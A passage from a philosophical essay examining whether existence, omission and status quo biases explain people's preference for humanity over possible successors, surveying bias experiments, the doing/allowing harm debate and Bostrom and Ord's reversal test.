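odds that a thing is good, given that it survived = prior odds × P(survival | good) ÷ P(survival | bad)

If 60 per cent of a town's good restaurants last ten years and only 20 per cent of its bad ones do, someone who starts with even odds that a restaurant is good should move to three to one on learning that it has lasted ten years. If bad restaurants lasted just as often, she would learn nothing from its age. A restaurant's age is informative because diners notice bad meals and go elsewhere. Patients often can't tell whether a treatment helped, because many of them would have recovered anyway, so a bad treatment can last, as bloodletting did for some two thousand years.

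For similar reasons, being common is weak evidence that a thing is good, and people overestimate how strong it is. Reit (2017) had people choose between common and less common items, such as vanilla ice cream and tiramisu, and predict what others would choose. In a sample of 190, people correctly predicted that the common item would be more popular, but they overestimated the margin. On average they predicted that 63 per cent would choose it, and 55 per cent did.

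Marriage is a harder case than restaurants. In his dissent from the 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples in the United States a right to marry, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that heterosexual marriage had existed for millennia in societies all over the world. Tworek and Cimpian allow that he may have been arguing like Edmund Burke, who valued institutions that had lasted. A custom that lasts so long in so many places probably does something useful, such as settling who looks after children. But the survival of the whole institution is weak evidence about any one part of it. For much of that history, marriage also gave husbands legal authority over their wives, and in many countries it has continued without that authority. The age of marriage therefore can't show that excluding same-sex couples helped it last.

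Slavery is also ancient and was widespread. It lasted because it enriched people who had the power to maintain it, while the people it harmed could neither leave nor abolish it. Its survival shows that it was effective at extracting labour, but doesn't justify extracting labour that way. Survival counts in an institution's favour mainly when the people it harms can change it or leave.

### Humanity, which exists and is old

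*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years. That is strong evidence that human beings are good at surviving and reproducing, but a cruel or miserable species might do so equally well. Humanity's age is therefore poor evidence of its moral worth, even if evolution has adapted particular human traits to their circumstances. If people still treat its age as a merit, existence bias is a plausible explanation.

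The bias makes testable predictions. People should think better of humanity because it exists even when nobody mentions a successor, whereas status quo bias requires an alternative. They should also rate humanity more highly after reading that the genus *Homo* is over two million years old than after reading that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Both statements are true, so the experiment would not require deception. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, people should value humanity's continuation less after reading that mammals were able to flourish because an asteroid killed off the large dinosaurs than after reading that humans prevailed through intelligence and cooperation.

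The bias can't be very powerful by itself, because hardly anyone concludes that war and cancer are good, even though both have existed for a very long time. Existence, like the status quo label, may matter most where people have no strong view, as with billboards and chocolate.

No one in the experiments described here judged a species, so the evidence does not directly address the replacement case. A closer test would describe a distant planet with two intelligent species, neither of them human or familiar to the participants. Half the participants would be told that the first species may replace the second, and the other half the reverse. All would then judge which future is better. If people favoured whichever species was already there, such judgments would be susceptible to a bias towards what exists. Distinguishing existence bias from status quo bias would require separate ratings of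 each species, with no replacement in prospect.

Researchers would still need to show that the bias affects what people think about humanity. If it does, participants who favoured the existing aliens should also be keener than others to preserve humanity, even after researchers allow for participants' loyalty to their own species and doubts about machine consciousness. Asking participants for their reasons would not settle the question, as the chocolate tasters showed. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* adds that biased people may offer sound arguments and still leave out important ones or weigh them badly. Researchers could check for this by asking participants to list arguments for each alien species and seeing whether they list more for the one that was there first.

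## Omission bias, and the difference between replacing humanity and letting it fade

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) mentions an earlier experiment in which many people would not vaccinate a child against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 if the vaccine killed 5 in 10,000. Stories about humanity's successors usually involve somebody acting to replace humanity, so some of the resistance to replacement may be to the act rather than the result. Whether that would be a mistake is disputed, because many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

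### Experiments on harmful inaction

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that the club's salad dressing contains an ingredient that will make Ivan ill. In some endings, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John, who could warn him, says nothing. Thirty-seven students rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendations, and one rated it as more immoral.

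A recommendation may suggest a firmer intention to do harm than silence does. So in a second experiment, with 36 people, John stayed silent only because Ivan ordered the dressing just as John was about to recommend it. Thirty-three people said John's intention was the same whether he recommended the dressing or stayed silent, and 10 of them still thought recommending it was worse. That is a much smaller share than in the first experiment, but Spranca and colleagues had also changed how they asked the question, so equal intentions may not explain the whole drop.

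Another experiment put 48 people in the position of the person deciding. In some versions, an infection had a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this had a 15 per cent chance of causing the same damage. In others, the two risks were swapped. Across all versions, people rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. The bias mostly changed how good or bad an option seemed, and only occasionally which one people preferred. They favoured inaction in 13 per cent of the comparisons where it was riskier, and treatment in 2 per cent of the comparisons where treatment was riskier.

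People also cared whether the harm would have happened without the person they were judging. In one scenario, a soldier avoids a difficult mission because a radio message never arrives. In one version, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it. In the other, his body is blocking the antenna and he does not move. He does nothing in either version, yet 14 of 27 people thought it worse to stay in the way. If humanity fades, it would have faded without almost any one individual, so people may hold nobody responsible.

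*Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 people, again found that people rated harm as more immoral when it came from an act than from an omission. Different people saw different versions, so the result does not depend on seeing the act and the omission side by side.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and estimated the difference between judgments of acts and omissions at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen verdict on a harmful act is harsher than a randomly chosen verdict on a harmful omission about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias. There were some signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published, but the effect remained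 after most corrections for this. An earlier version of the analysis, Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, put the effect at 0.80, so we can be much more confident that the effect exists than about how large it is.

Omission bias was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. *The omission strategy* treats judgments and decisions as separate phenomena and argues that the first can explain the second. If that is right, someone might stand by during a succession because few people would blame her for it, whatever she thought of the result.

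### Doing nothing and keeping things as they are

Ritov and Baron separated reluctance to act from attachment to the status quo by adding cases in which the current option would end unless someone objected. Fifty students chose between pairs of options in five everyday matters, such as library rules and medical insurance. Each student faced each choice in nine versions, which differed in which option was current and which required the student to act by pressing a key.

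Most choices stayed the same from one version to another. When a student's choice changed between two versions that differed only in what required action, the change favoured inaction 72 per cent of the time. When it changed between two versions that differed only in which option was the status quo, the change favoured the status quo 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. When both options required action, however, 62 per cent of the changes favoured the status quo.

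A third experiment, with 25 students, tested reluctance to act against preference for the status quo. In 27 per cent of cases, students allowed a change to an option they had liked less. They blocked a change to one they had liked more in only 10 per cent. Ritov and Baron conclude that reluctance to act explains at least part of what earlier researchers had called status quo bias.

Reluctance to act protects humanity only if humanity survives by default. If successors will take over unless people resist, the same reluctance helps the successors. Anyone who tries to debunk the preference for humanity by attributing it to a bias toward the default therefore has to say what the default is.

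Omission bias may also depend on a prior judgment about which outcome is worse. *Reference points and omission bias*, by Baron and Ritov, describes later experiments that again varied the status quo and the act independently. People always judged acts leading to the worse outcome more harshly than omissions leading to it, but for the better outcome the difference shrank or reversed. Someone who thought the successors' future was better would then have little reason to judge it more harshly because a person had brought it about. The bias can make the end of humanity look worse to people who already think it bad, but it is less likely to be why they think so. There are exceptions. In one of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, nine of 32 people ranked a man who diverts a runaway train from three workers towards two below a man who leaves a train heading for two, even though the diversion put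 fewer workers in danger.

### Why many philosophers defend the distinction

Spranca and colleagues call these judgments biased because they assume, following philosophers such as Jonathan Bennett and Peter Singer, that acts and omissions do not differ morally when intentions and consequences are the same. If doing harm is morally different from allowing it, some of their participants may have been right. That difference does less to justify the choices patients make for themselves. A patient who accepts a 20 per cent risk to avoid a treatment with a 15 per cent risk is not protecting anyone else from injury, so her preference for inaction is hard to defend.

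In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) bases the distinction between doing and allowing harm on the difference between a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them. She argues that negative duties are generally stricter. Doing harm breaks a negative duty, while allowing it usually breaks at most a positive one, so doing harm is harder to justify.

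Foot tests her principle that negative duties (not to harm) are stricter than positive duties (to help) with two cases that each set five lives against one. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only towards five men or towards one. He will break a negative duty either way, so he should steer towards the one. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. He would break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, and Foot thinks he may not. Judith Jarvis Thomson later changed the tram case so that a bystander, not the driver, decides whether to divert the tram. The bystander would be killing one person instead of letting five die, yet many people think she may do it. Defenders of Foot's principle must therefore either allow an exception or give a reason to reject that verdict.

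Foot's distinction differs from the one between acts and omissions. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by an omission. A donor who cancels a payment that would have saved a starving child acts, but arguably only allows the child to die.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, starts from what it means for a person's body to be her own. If others could injure her whenever they stood to gain more than she stood to lose, her wishes would never decide whether they could do so, and her body would in effect belong to the community. Quinn argues that her body is hers only if her refusal sometimes outweighs the greater needs of others. Her right against being harmed protects her wishes, so it does not apply if she wants the harm.

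Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this argument does not single out negative rights. Giving special weight to a person's wishes about the upper half of her body would also give her some authority over it, though that would be an absurd place to draw the line. Quinn needs to show why the line should fall between injuring someone and failing to help her.

Shelly Kagan asks what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his objection as a series of failed tests. One test says that a person does harm if it would not have happened had she never existed. This test misclassifies a king who refuses food to his younger brother. Had the king never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king only allows him to starve. Another test says that a person does harm if it would not have happened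 had she behaved differently. By that test, someone who watches a swimmer drown and could have saved her also does the harm, so the distinction disappears. Critics such as Kagan and Bennett conclude that no account can both fit ordinary judgments and identify something that matters morally.

Fiona Woollard answers by building on Foot's account, which she calls promising but incomplete. In her view, a person does harm when an unbroken chain of what she calls substantial facts leads from their conduct to something that belongs to the victim. Pushing a boulder that crushes a walker is part of such a chain, while failing to stop the boulder is a condition for the harm but not part of the chain.

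Woollard then argues that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if they have two protections. Others must not intrude on them by causing harm, and morality must not place them permanently at the service of whoever needs help. The first protection requires a rule against doing harm, and the second requires permission to allow some harm. This gives Howard-Snyder a reason for drawing the line where Quinn draws it, and it gives Kagan an account to test by whether it sorts clear cases correctly. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her 2015 book, argues that the account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

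### Four routes to the same end

The four cases below all end with no human beings alive and the same flourishing successors on Earth.

| Case | What happens | Does anyone die early? | Have people agreed to the end of humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Someone kills all humans to make room for successors | Everyone | No |
| Persuasion | An honest campaign convinces everyone to stop having children | No one | Yes |
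| Fading | Birth rates fall to nothing while machines take over | No one | Nobody asks them |
| Standing by | People who could stop a succession already under way decline to | Depends on the succession | Depends on the succession |

Foot, Quinn and Woollard would all object to killing people in order to replace humanity. Such killing treats human bodies as a resource to use wherever they do the most good, the arrangement Quinn describes. But someone can condemn the killing without thinking the resulting world is worse, just as they can condemn Foot's judge, who has one innocent person executed to save five, and still agree that it is better for one person to die than five.

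In the persuasion case, the campaign is an act that ends humanity, so omission bias would make it look worse than letting humanity fade. The doing-allowing distinction, however, gives little reason to object, because nobody who accepts an honest argument is injured against her will, and children who are never conceived have no bodies or belongings to intrude on. Someone who thinks persuasion is worse than fading would need another objection, such as that the campaign manipulates people. Shiller's plan to make each generation smaller without force is close to this case.

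Neither omission bias nor the distinction gives people much reason to object to fading, because the decline has many causes and would continue without any particular person. Foot describes an exception in which people withhold food from a beggar because they want his body for medical research. They only let him die, but she thinks we are inclined to see this as breaking a negative duty. A government would have a similar motive if it could cheaply help people have the children they want but held back because it wanted machines to have the land. The comparison is limited because nobody loses their life in the fading case, as the beggar does.

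How wrong it is to stand by depends on who is standing by and what they are letting happen. If the machines are killing people, those who could stop them are letting people die, and that can be as bad as killing. Foot thinks, for example, that letting one's own child starve can be as bad as poisoning the child. A government has duties to its citizens that a passer-by does not. Such roles seem to matter to ordinary people too. Ritov and Baron cite earlier work in which people favoured action over inaction when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected.

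Someone who started the succession by building the machines, and now declines to switch them off, may be doing something worse than merely allowing harm but not as bad as doing it. Jason Hanna imagines someone who poisoned a teapot this morning and could still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If she stays silent, she allows her earlier act to become a killing. Hanna thinks she must warn the drinker even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning. But she may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. Her silence therefore seems to fall between allowing harm and doing it.

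Some apparent inaction is interference. In a case from Jeff McMahan, a firefighter sets up a net under a person jumping from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy takes it away. McMahan counts this as killing, although the enemy only removes a barrier. He judges people more leniently when they withdraw their own help and continuing it would take further effort. By this reasoning, someone who disables another person's safeguard against a lethal succession is interfering. She also can't excuse herself by saying that somebody else would have disabled it. In Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer who tortures a man to death has killed him, even though a colleague was waiting to do it in his place.

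### Holding killing and consent fixed

Someone who is horrified by the killing case but untroubled by fading may be reacting to the difference between acting and not acting. She could just as well be reacting to eight billion early deaths, or to the victims' lack of consent. Because the two cases differ in all of these ways, comparing them can't show which one explains her reaction.

A fairer comparison keeps the deaths the same. In one case, someone releases a virus that painlessly kills everyone. In the other, someone with the same motive could easily stop a natural virus from doing this but doesn't. Nobody has agreed to die in either case. If releasing the virus still seems worse, the deaths can't be the reason.

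Persuasion and fading can also be compared, since nobody dies early in either, but a fair comparison requires the same consent in both. Everyone in the persuasion case has accepted the end of humanity, whereas couples who decide against children have agreed only to their own childlessness. Many of them might be dismayed to learn the combined effect of their choices. If fading seemed worse, the missing agreement might be the reason. To remove this difference, one could suppose that people in the fading case also know where the decline is leading and accept it.

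Both comparisons are needed because a factor can matter in some circumstances without mattering in all of them. Kagan made this point against James Rachels, who compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who finds his cousin drowning and watches. Rachels thought the two equally bad, and inferred that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Even if persuasion and fading turn out to be equally acceptable, the difference between doing and allowing may still matter a great deal where people die unwillingly. Quinn's theory predicts this, because rights against harm lapse when people accept the harm.

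Researchers who run such comparisons should describe events plainly and not ask participants whether humanity was killed or allowed to die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that moral disapproval affects whether people classify conduct as doing or allowing. Someone who hates the idea of humanity fading may therefore call it killing.

### If humanity survives only when someone acts

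The default can also be reversed. In one version of a hypothetical case, a council pays for childcare, and human births will stay steady unless it votes to end the payments. If it does, births will fall to nothing over several generations. In the other version, the council pays for nothing and births are already falling to nothing, but they will recover if it votes to begin payments. In both versions, the payments cost the same, nobody dies early, the population will accept either result, and the successors described earlier take over if humanity ends.

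Omission bias should favour humanity in the first version and the successors in the second. The doing-allowing distinction gives little reason to treat the versions differently. When the council ends its payments, it withdraws its own help, which McMahan counts as allowing, and the people affected accept the outcome anyway. Omission bias is therefore the most likely explanation if someone opposes ending the payments but would not vote to begin them.

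The action that saves humanity has to be as harmless as this one. If people could survive only by destroying conscious machines, a defender of the doing-allowing distinction might think the human future better and still refuse, because she accepts a limit on what she may do to the machines.

What the council should do is also a separate question from which future is better. Someone who would let births fall may still think the world worse for it, just as she can regret a stranger's death that she had no duty to prevent. In Ritov and Baron's third experiment, students sometimes gave up options they had preferred. We can conclude that someone's resistance to replacing humanity concerned the act and not the value of humanity only if she also thinks the future in which humanity fades is no worse.

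In both versions, other people would vote to save humanity and would say the human future is better. Neither omission bias nor the doing-allowing distinction can explain this resistance, because in the second version omission bias favors letting births fall and the distinction gives no reason to object to that.

Status quo bias could still be responsible, because humans are the ones who exist in both versions. A third version, in which nothing happens by default and the council must sign either an order that keeps humanity going or one that lets it fade, would help to show how far the bias goes. Ritov and Baron found a modest preference for the status quo in choices of this kind. Someone who signs for humanity here too is not avoiding action, but she may still be favouring whichever beings were there first.

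## The reversal test and the ways to meet it

A researcher has to show people several versions of the same case to separate status quo bias from reluctance to act. Bostrom and Ord developed the reversal test, which anyone can apply to her own judgments without an experiment, for a debate about raising human intelligence. She takes a change she opposes, imagines the opposite change, and asks whether she would oppose that too.

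### Safe cognitive enhancement

Bostrom and Ord suppose that genetic engineers can make people more intelligent, safely and at an affordable price. Critics of enhancement have worried that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder, invent deadlier weapons or oppress everyone else. Others doubt that enhancement would bring much benefit. Søren Holm asked what would happen to the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge if everybody could go there. Kean Birch argued in 2005 that if all parents selected for intelligence, no child would gain an advantage over any other.

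Nobody can calculate the long-run effects of raising everyone's intelligence, so both sides rely partly on intuition, which a bias can distort. Bostrom and Ord therefore ask the critics whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence by some equally safe method. Most people who oppose raising intelligence would oppose lowering it too. That commits them to the view that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.

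The general test applies to any parameter, meaning a quantity that can be larger or smaller. If someone thinks that increasing it would have bad overall consequences and that decreasing it would too, she has to explain why no change to it could improve matters. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The second question can be awkward even for someone who has never considered what level of intelligence would be best. If intelligence only helped people get ahead of one another, lowering everyone's equally would do no harm. Anyone who thinks it would be a disaster must believe that intelligence has benefits beyond competitive advantage.

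People who oppose a change but would welcome the opposite change pass the reversal test without further explanation. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He seems to think parents already control too much, so Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass.

### Why a local optimum would be a coincidence

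Suppose a trait can take any value from 0 to 100, and society does best, and equally well, when the trait is at 25 or 75. Outcomes worsen at the same steady rate on both sides of each best value. A society at 25.3 is 0.3 away from the nearest one. Moving up one unit would leave it 1.3 away, and moving down one unit would leave it 0.7 away, so either step makes things worse. A society at 25.6 can improve by moving down one unit to 24.6.

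One-unit steps in both directions are therefore harmful only between 24.5 and 25.5 and between 74.5 and 75.5. These ranges make up 2 per cent of the scale, so if nothing has steered society towards a peak, the chance that it is in one of them is one in fifty, and anyone confident that it is there needs evidence.

With steps of ten units, the result is different. A society at 21 would overshoot the peak by moving up to 31 and would move further from it by going down to 11. Both steps are harmful anywhere between 20 and 30 or between 70 and 80, which is 20 per cent of the scale, so being in that region is not much of a coincidence. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test tends to give a less definite verdict on very large changes.

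The 2 per cent figure also depends on how many peaks the curve has. If there were 25, one every four units, a one-unit step in either direction would make things worse from a quarter of all positions. Bostrom and Ord assume that a curve typically has only a few peaks. That seems reasonable for many traits, but nobody has measured how well societies would do at each possible level of average intelligence.

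Even when a local optimum is very unlikely, the test doesn't identify which of the two judgments is mistaken, since status quo bias could have produced either. Hardly anyone will conclude that people ought to be less intelligent, so a critic who gives up the claim that we are at a local optimum has little choice but to accept enhancement. When the opposite change is less obviously bad, the critic could accept that change instead.

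### Four explanations for leaving intelligence alone

Perhaps evolution has already found the best value. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to an optimum, because natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too small or too large. Bostrom and Ord give four reasons why the same argument fails for intelligence:

- People no longer live as their ancestors did. A sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce and now contributes to obesity and diabetes, while reading and long concentration on abstract material have become important.
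- The costs have changed. A larger brain needs more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now easy to get and surgeons can perform caesareans.
- Evolution may never have tried the better value. Some traits help only when fully developed and are a handicap at every stage before that.
- Evolution selects for leaving descendants and not, as Shiller also points out, for living well.

*Normal Human Variation* by Kahane and Savulescu (2015) makes a similar case about the biological states that underlie human capacities. They say that the natural level of such a state is not simply random, but that blind influences such as evolution are unlikely to have set it at the level people's values would favour. In the example with two peaks, suppose evolution had brought a trait to somewhere within five units of a peak. The chance that it was at a local optimum, where no one-unit change would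 improve it, would rise from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. There would still be a 90 per cent chance that a small change in one direction would help.

A critic could instead argue that the change itself would be too disruptive. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, yet the disruption of switching might outweigh the benefits for the United States. This reply doesn't require the current state to be a local optimum, because disruption counts against a change in either direction. Similarly, teachers of enhanced children would need new curricula, and ordinary parents might struggle to raise children much cleverer than themselves. Bostrom and Ord answer that the disruption would happen only once, while the benefits would be permanent. Schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and nobody thinks the clever children of less clever parents should have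 been born with less talent. Bostrom and Ord admit that people have to weigh the disruption against the benefits by intuition, which is one reason they also propose a double reversal test.

Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, replies to them and raises a harm from change that they give little attention. He cites the economist Richard Layard's claim that a loss affects people's happiness twice as much as a gain. Suppose a reform gives people three units of something good and takes away two. If gains and losses count equally, this is a net gain of one, but if losses count double, it is a net loss of one. Undoing the reform once it is established would return the two units and take away three, a net loss of four. Both the reform and its reversal then look bad, whichever state society starts in.

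This explains both judgments without appealing to bias, provided people really do feel the losses that strongly. But people born after the reform never had the old arrangement to lose, and Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. Birch's point therefore supports delaying a change, or compensating the generation that lives through it, more than it supports keeping things as they are permanently.

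Another possible explanation is risk. A society may know that it is not at an optimum and still stay put because change might bring a small gain or a large loss. A 90 per cent chance of gaining one unit is not worth a 10 per cent chance of losing twenty. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning but deny that uncertainty by itself favours the status quo, since the results could also be much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Greater intelligence might also reduce other dangers, for instance by helping people deal with pandemics, so even a cautious person has some reason to want it.

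The example of the tribe is weaker than it looks because it is a single case that turned out well, and the people who call it a success are the ones who benefited. The step from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is also enormous, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is least definite about changes of that size. Their point about pandemics is better because it also applies to modest enhancements.

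The last explanation comes from person-affecting ethics. Someone who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone decides, may see no reason to create cleverer people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord answer that it is hard to deny that selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability would be a bad idea. Anyone who agrees should explain why their reasons do not also favour selecting for more intelligence. Some of these reasons concern people alive today, who might prefer cleverer children or get better care from them in old age.

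This answer does not fully succeed. Many people believe that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be very hard but that nobody has a duty to create happier people. A person who believes this can oppose selecting for severe disability and be indifferent to selecting for brilliance. But she doesn't think brilliance would make things worse, so the reversal test does not apply to her.

For people who already exist, the person-affecting reply is much weaker. Lowering one's own intelligence by swallowing lead paint would be foolish, so a person who thinks a slight gain would also be bad for her needs to explain why her present intelligence is ideal. A very large enhancement might turn her into a different person, which could be bad for the person she is now. Bostrom and Ord compare this to growing up, which changes children profoundly but which nobody considers bad for them. In a note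 to this comparison, they concede that the test is weak when changes are large.

### Lifespan and height

In *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, expressed many reservations about using medicine to extend healthy life. It then wondered whether lifespans had already grown too long, and whether people should give back some of the past century's gains if they could. The council said it would not favour that, but also that it did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject. They argue that if both longer and shorter lives would be worse, the council should have explained why. They add that it might have concluded that shorter lives would be better after all, which would also have been worth knowing.

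The council has a partial defence. It described problems with "substantially longer lifespans". Someone can think that living to 200 would be worse than living to 80, and that living to 40 would be worse too, without thinking that 80 is the best possible age to die. She would still have to say whether an extra two or three years would be good. If she agrees that they would, she objects only to large extensions and has no reason to oppose a modest one.

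Height is a case where the status quo passes the reversal test. Clothes, vehicles and houses suit people of the present height, and making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit. The cost of adjusting is enough to justify leaving height alone. If something were about to make people shorter, the same cost might justify giving them growth hormone, and then stopping the treatment if the threat went away. Bostrom and Ord don't mean the example to be realistic. Better nutrition has in fact raised average height, and trying to halt that trend would be absurd.

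Whether an appeal to equality passes the reversal test depends on who would change. If only the rich could afford to become more intelligent, the gap between them and everyone else would grow. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Someone who says no cannot be putting equality above everything else, so she has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich strikes the right balance between equality and other values. If a person has average well-being, raising or lowering it makes society less equal, so her present level is a local optimum for equality. That doesn't settle whether changing it would have bad consequences overall.

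### What someone who fails the test has to concede

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the test with a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. If people oppose both 70 and 50, they should be able to say why 60 is best. The blog notes that this seems banal, since people ought to justify their beliefs anyway. Usually the person who proposes a change has to defend it. Under the test, once she has given some reason for the change and her opponents have also rejected the reverse, they have to defend the present value.

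A speed limit is easier to defend than a biological trait because officials chose it and can adjust it in response to accident figures. Bostrom and Ord remark that their test sometimes seems less effective at changing minds about economic policy than about human modification. They suggest that people are less biased about economic policy because they have more experience with it. Another possible explanation is that policies people have revised many times are more often near an optimum than traits nobody chose.

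If someone can't defend the present value, Bostrom and Ord claim only that there is reason to suspect her of bias. She might have a good reason that she can't yet put into words, or she might have reached the right answer by luck. They go somewhat further when people change their considered judgment after taking the test, inferring that status quo bias had affected the earlier judgment. But a person who changes her mind was not necessarily biased. The second question may have drawn her attention to something she had overlooked, such as the value of intelligence in curing disease.

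Evidence from outside the test can strengthen the suspicion of status quo bias. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* cites coffee, a mild cognitive enhancer that some countries once banned and that people later came to accept. If opposition to something fades as it becomes familiar, people probably objected partly because it was new. However, coffee is a hand-picked example, and people also learned that it was fairly harmless.

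The test covers only judgments about consequences, so it does not apply to someone who opposes genetic enhancement because she thinks parents have no right to design their children. Bostrom and Ord leave room for such constraints. They also set aside the view that an outcome is worth less if someone did wrong to bring it about. The test can still apply to part of a moral objection. If someone complains that enhancement would give the living too much control over the unborn, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be better for parents to have less control than they do now.

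### Changes that backfire

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's account of the test needs modifying, that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they miss a way to meet the burden of proof. Separately from Clarke's argument, a person can meet the burden by showing that attempts to change the parameter are likely to backfire, without showing that its present value is a local optimum.

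The local-optimum argument compares one value of a parameter with another, but in practice people can only try to reach a new value. In the example with two peaks, a society at 40 would be better off at 39. Suppose an attempt to get there has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, which gains one unit, and a 40 per cent chance of going wrong, which loses three. On average, the attempt makes things worse by 0.6 of a unit. An attempt to move up to 41 would be worse still, because even success would do harm. Someone is therefore right to oppose both attempts, even though the society is far from a peak.

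Bostrom and Ord could reply that this is the argument from risk again, which they have already said works when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. They could add that a person who dislikes a change will easily imagine how it might go wrong. Both replies are fair, but in some areas people have good evidence that interventions go wrong. Australians imported cane toads in 1935 to eat the beetles in their sugar cane, and the toads became a worse pest than the beetles. Someone who remembers the toads when she considers the next imported predator is not showing bias. Genetic engineers have no comparable record of raising intelligence across a whole population, so both the critics and the supporters of enhancement would be guessing at the odds.

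Nebel thinks that conservatives about value can meet the burden in yet another way, by giving reasons to preserve valuable things that already exist.

### Traits that depend on one another

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accuses Bostrom and Ord of a false dichotomy between believing that human nature is already optimal and endorsing cognitive enhancement. The height example rebuts most of this charge, because people in it can reject a change without believing that the present height is best.

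Nordmann makes his other, more interesting objection in a note about the double reversal test, where he says that a human being is not a "collection of parameters" that people can optimise separately. The objection also applies to the simple test. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) similarly argues that psychological, social and natural variables are so closely connected that examining one parameter at a time may not reveal the value of an established tendency.

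Bostrom and Ord's argument does not require traits to be independent, because they consider the overall consequences of a change, including its effects on other traits. But dependence between traits can make local optima much more common. Suppose that two traits work well only when they match, and that the value of a pair is their average minus twice the gap between them. If both are at 50, the value is 50. Raising one of them to 51 lowers the value to 48.5, and reducing it to 49 lowers the value to 47.5. The same pattern holds wherever the traits match, so every matched pair is a local optimum when only one trait changes at a time, even though raising both from 50 to 51 would increase the value to 51.

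If human traits were like this, the one-in-fifty figure would be badly misleading. People would be right to oppose small changes to any single trait, but they would still have no reason to think human nature as a whole could not be better. Evolution has matched some traits this way, such as heart size and body size. A critic of cognitive enhancement who uses this defence has to name the trait that would fall out of step with intelligence, such as patience or sympathy, and give some evidence that the match matters. She should then be willing to consider a proposal to raise both together.

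Birch objects that the test puts raising and lowering a trait on one continuous scale, when the two may do different kinds of harm. Enhancement might threaten equality, while making people less intelligent might threaten justice. This is not really an objection to the test, because it is the kind of explanation the test calls for. Too much and too little salt also spoil a soup in different ways. Birch still has to show that the harm to equality already outweighs the benefits of greater intelligence at the present level, not only at some higher one.

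### Where the burden should lie

Nordmann and *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* both dispute that defenders of the status quo should carry the burden of proof. Nordmann contrasts enhancement with global warming, where people who want action have had to produce evidence that the threat is real. He thinks Bostrom and Ord instead demand that people justify their refusal to prepare for a future that nobody can know, and he thinks ethical attention is too scarce for this. This may be a good reason to discuss something else, but it doesn't support someone who has already claimed that enhancement would turn out badly, since she is speculating about the same future.

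*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defends the bias. People rarely understand all the indirect effects of a change, so a general unease about novelty may have protected their ancestors from untested ideas, even if it misled them in particular cases. On this view, someone who can't explain her resistance to a change isn't necessarily mistaken. That much is right, but Bostrom and Ord's four doubts about evolution apply to this unease as much as to intelligence. An instinct that kept small groups alive may not be a good guide to whether gene therapy is safe. It would also count equally against vaccines and reckless experiments, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

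Supporters of enhancement may also be biased. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents could accuse them of favouring whatever is new, and *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (Hofmann, 2019) discusses a bias towards progress alongside status quo bias. The reversal test would detect such a bias only in someone who thinks that raising a trait and lowering it would both be improvements. That person has to explain why society is at a local minimum, which is about as unlikely as a local optimum. The test would not require an explanation from someone who wants only the increase, even if she wants it just because it is new.

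## The reversal test applied to the replacement of humanity

The opposite of replacing humanity is much harder to identify than the opposite of making people more intelligent, which is making them less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord say that their reversal test applies in principle to changes in a continuous parameter, but replacement exchanges one population for another, with no small step up or down.

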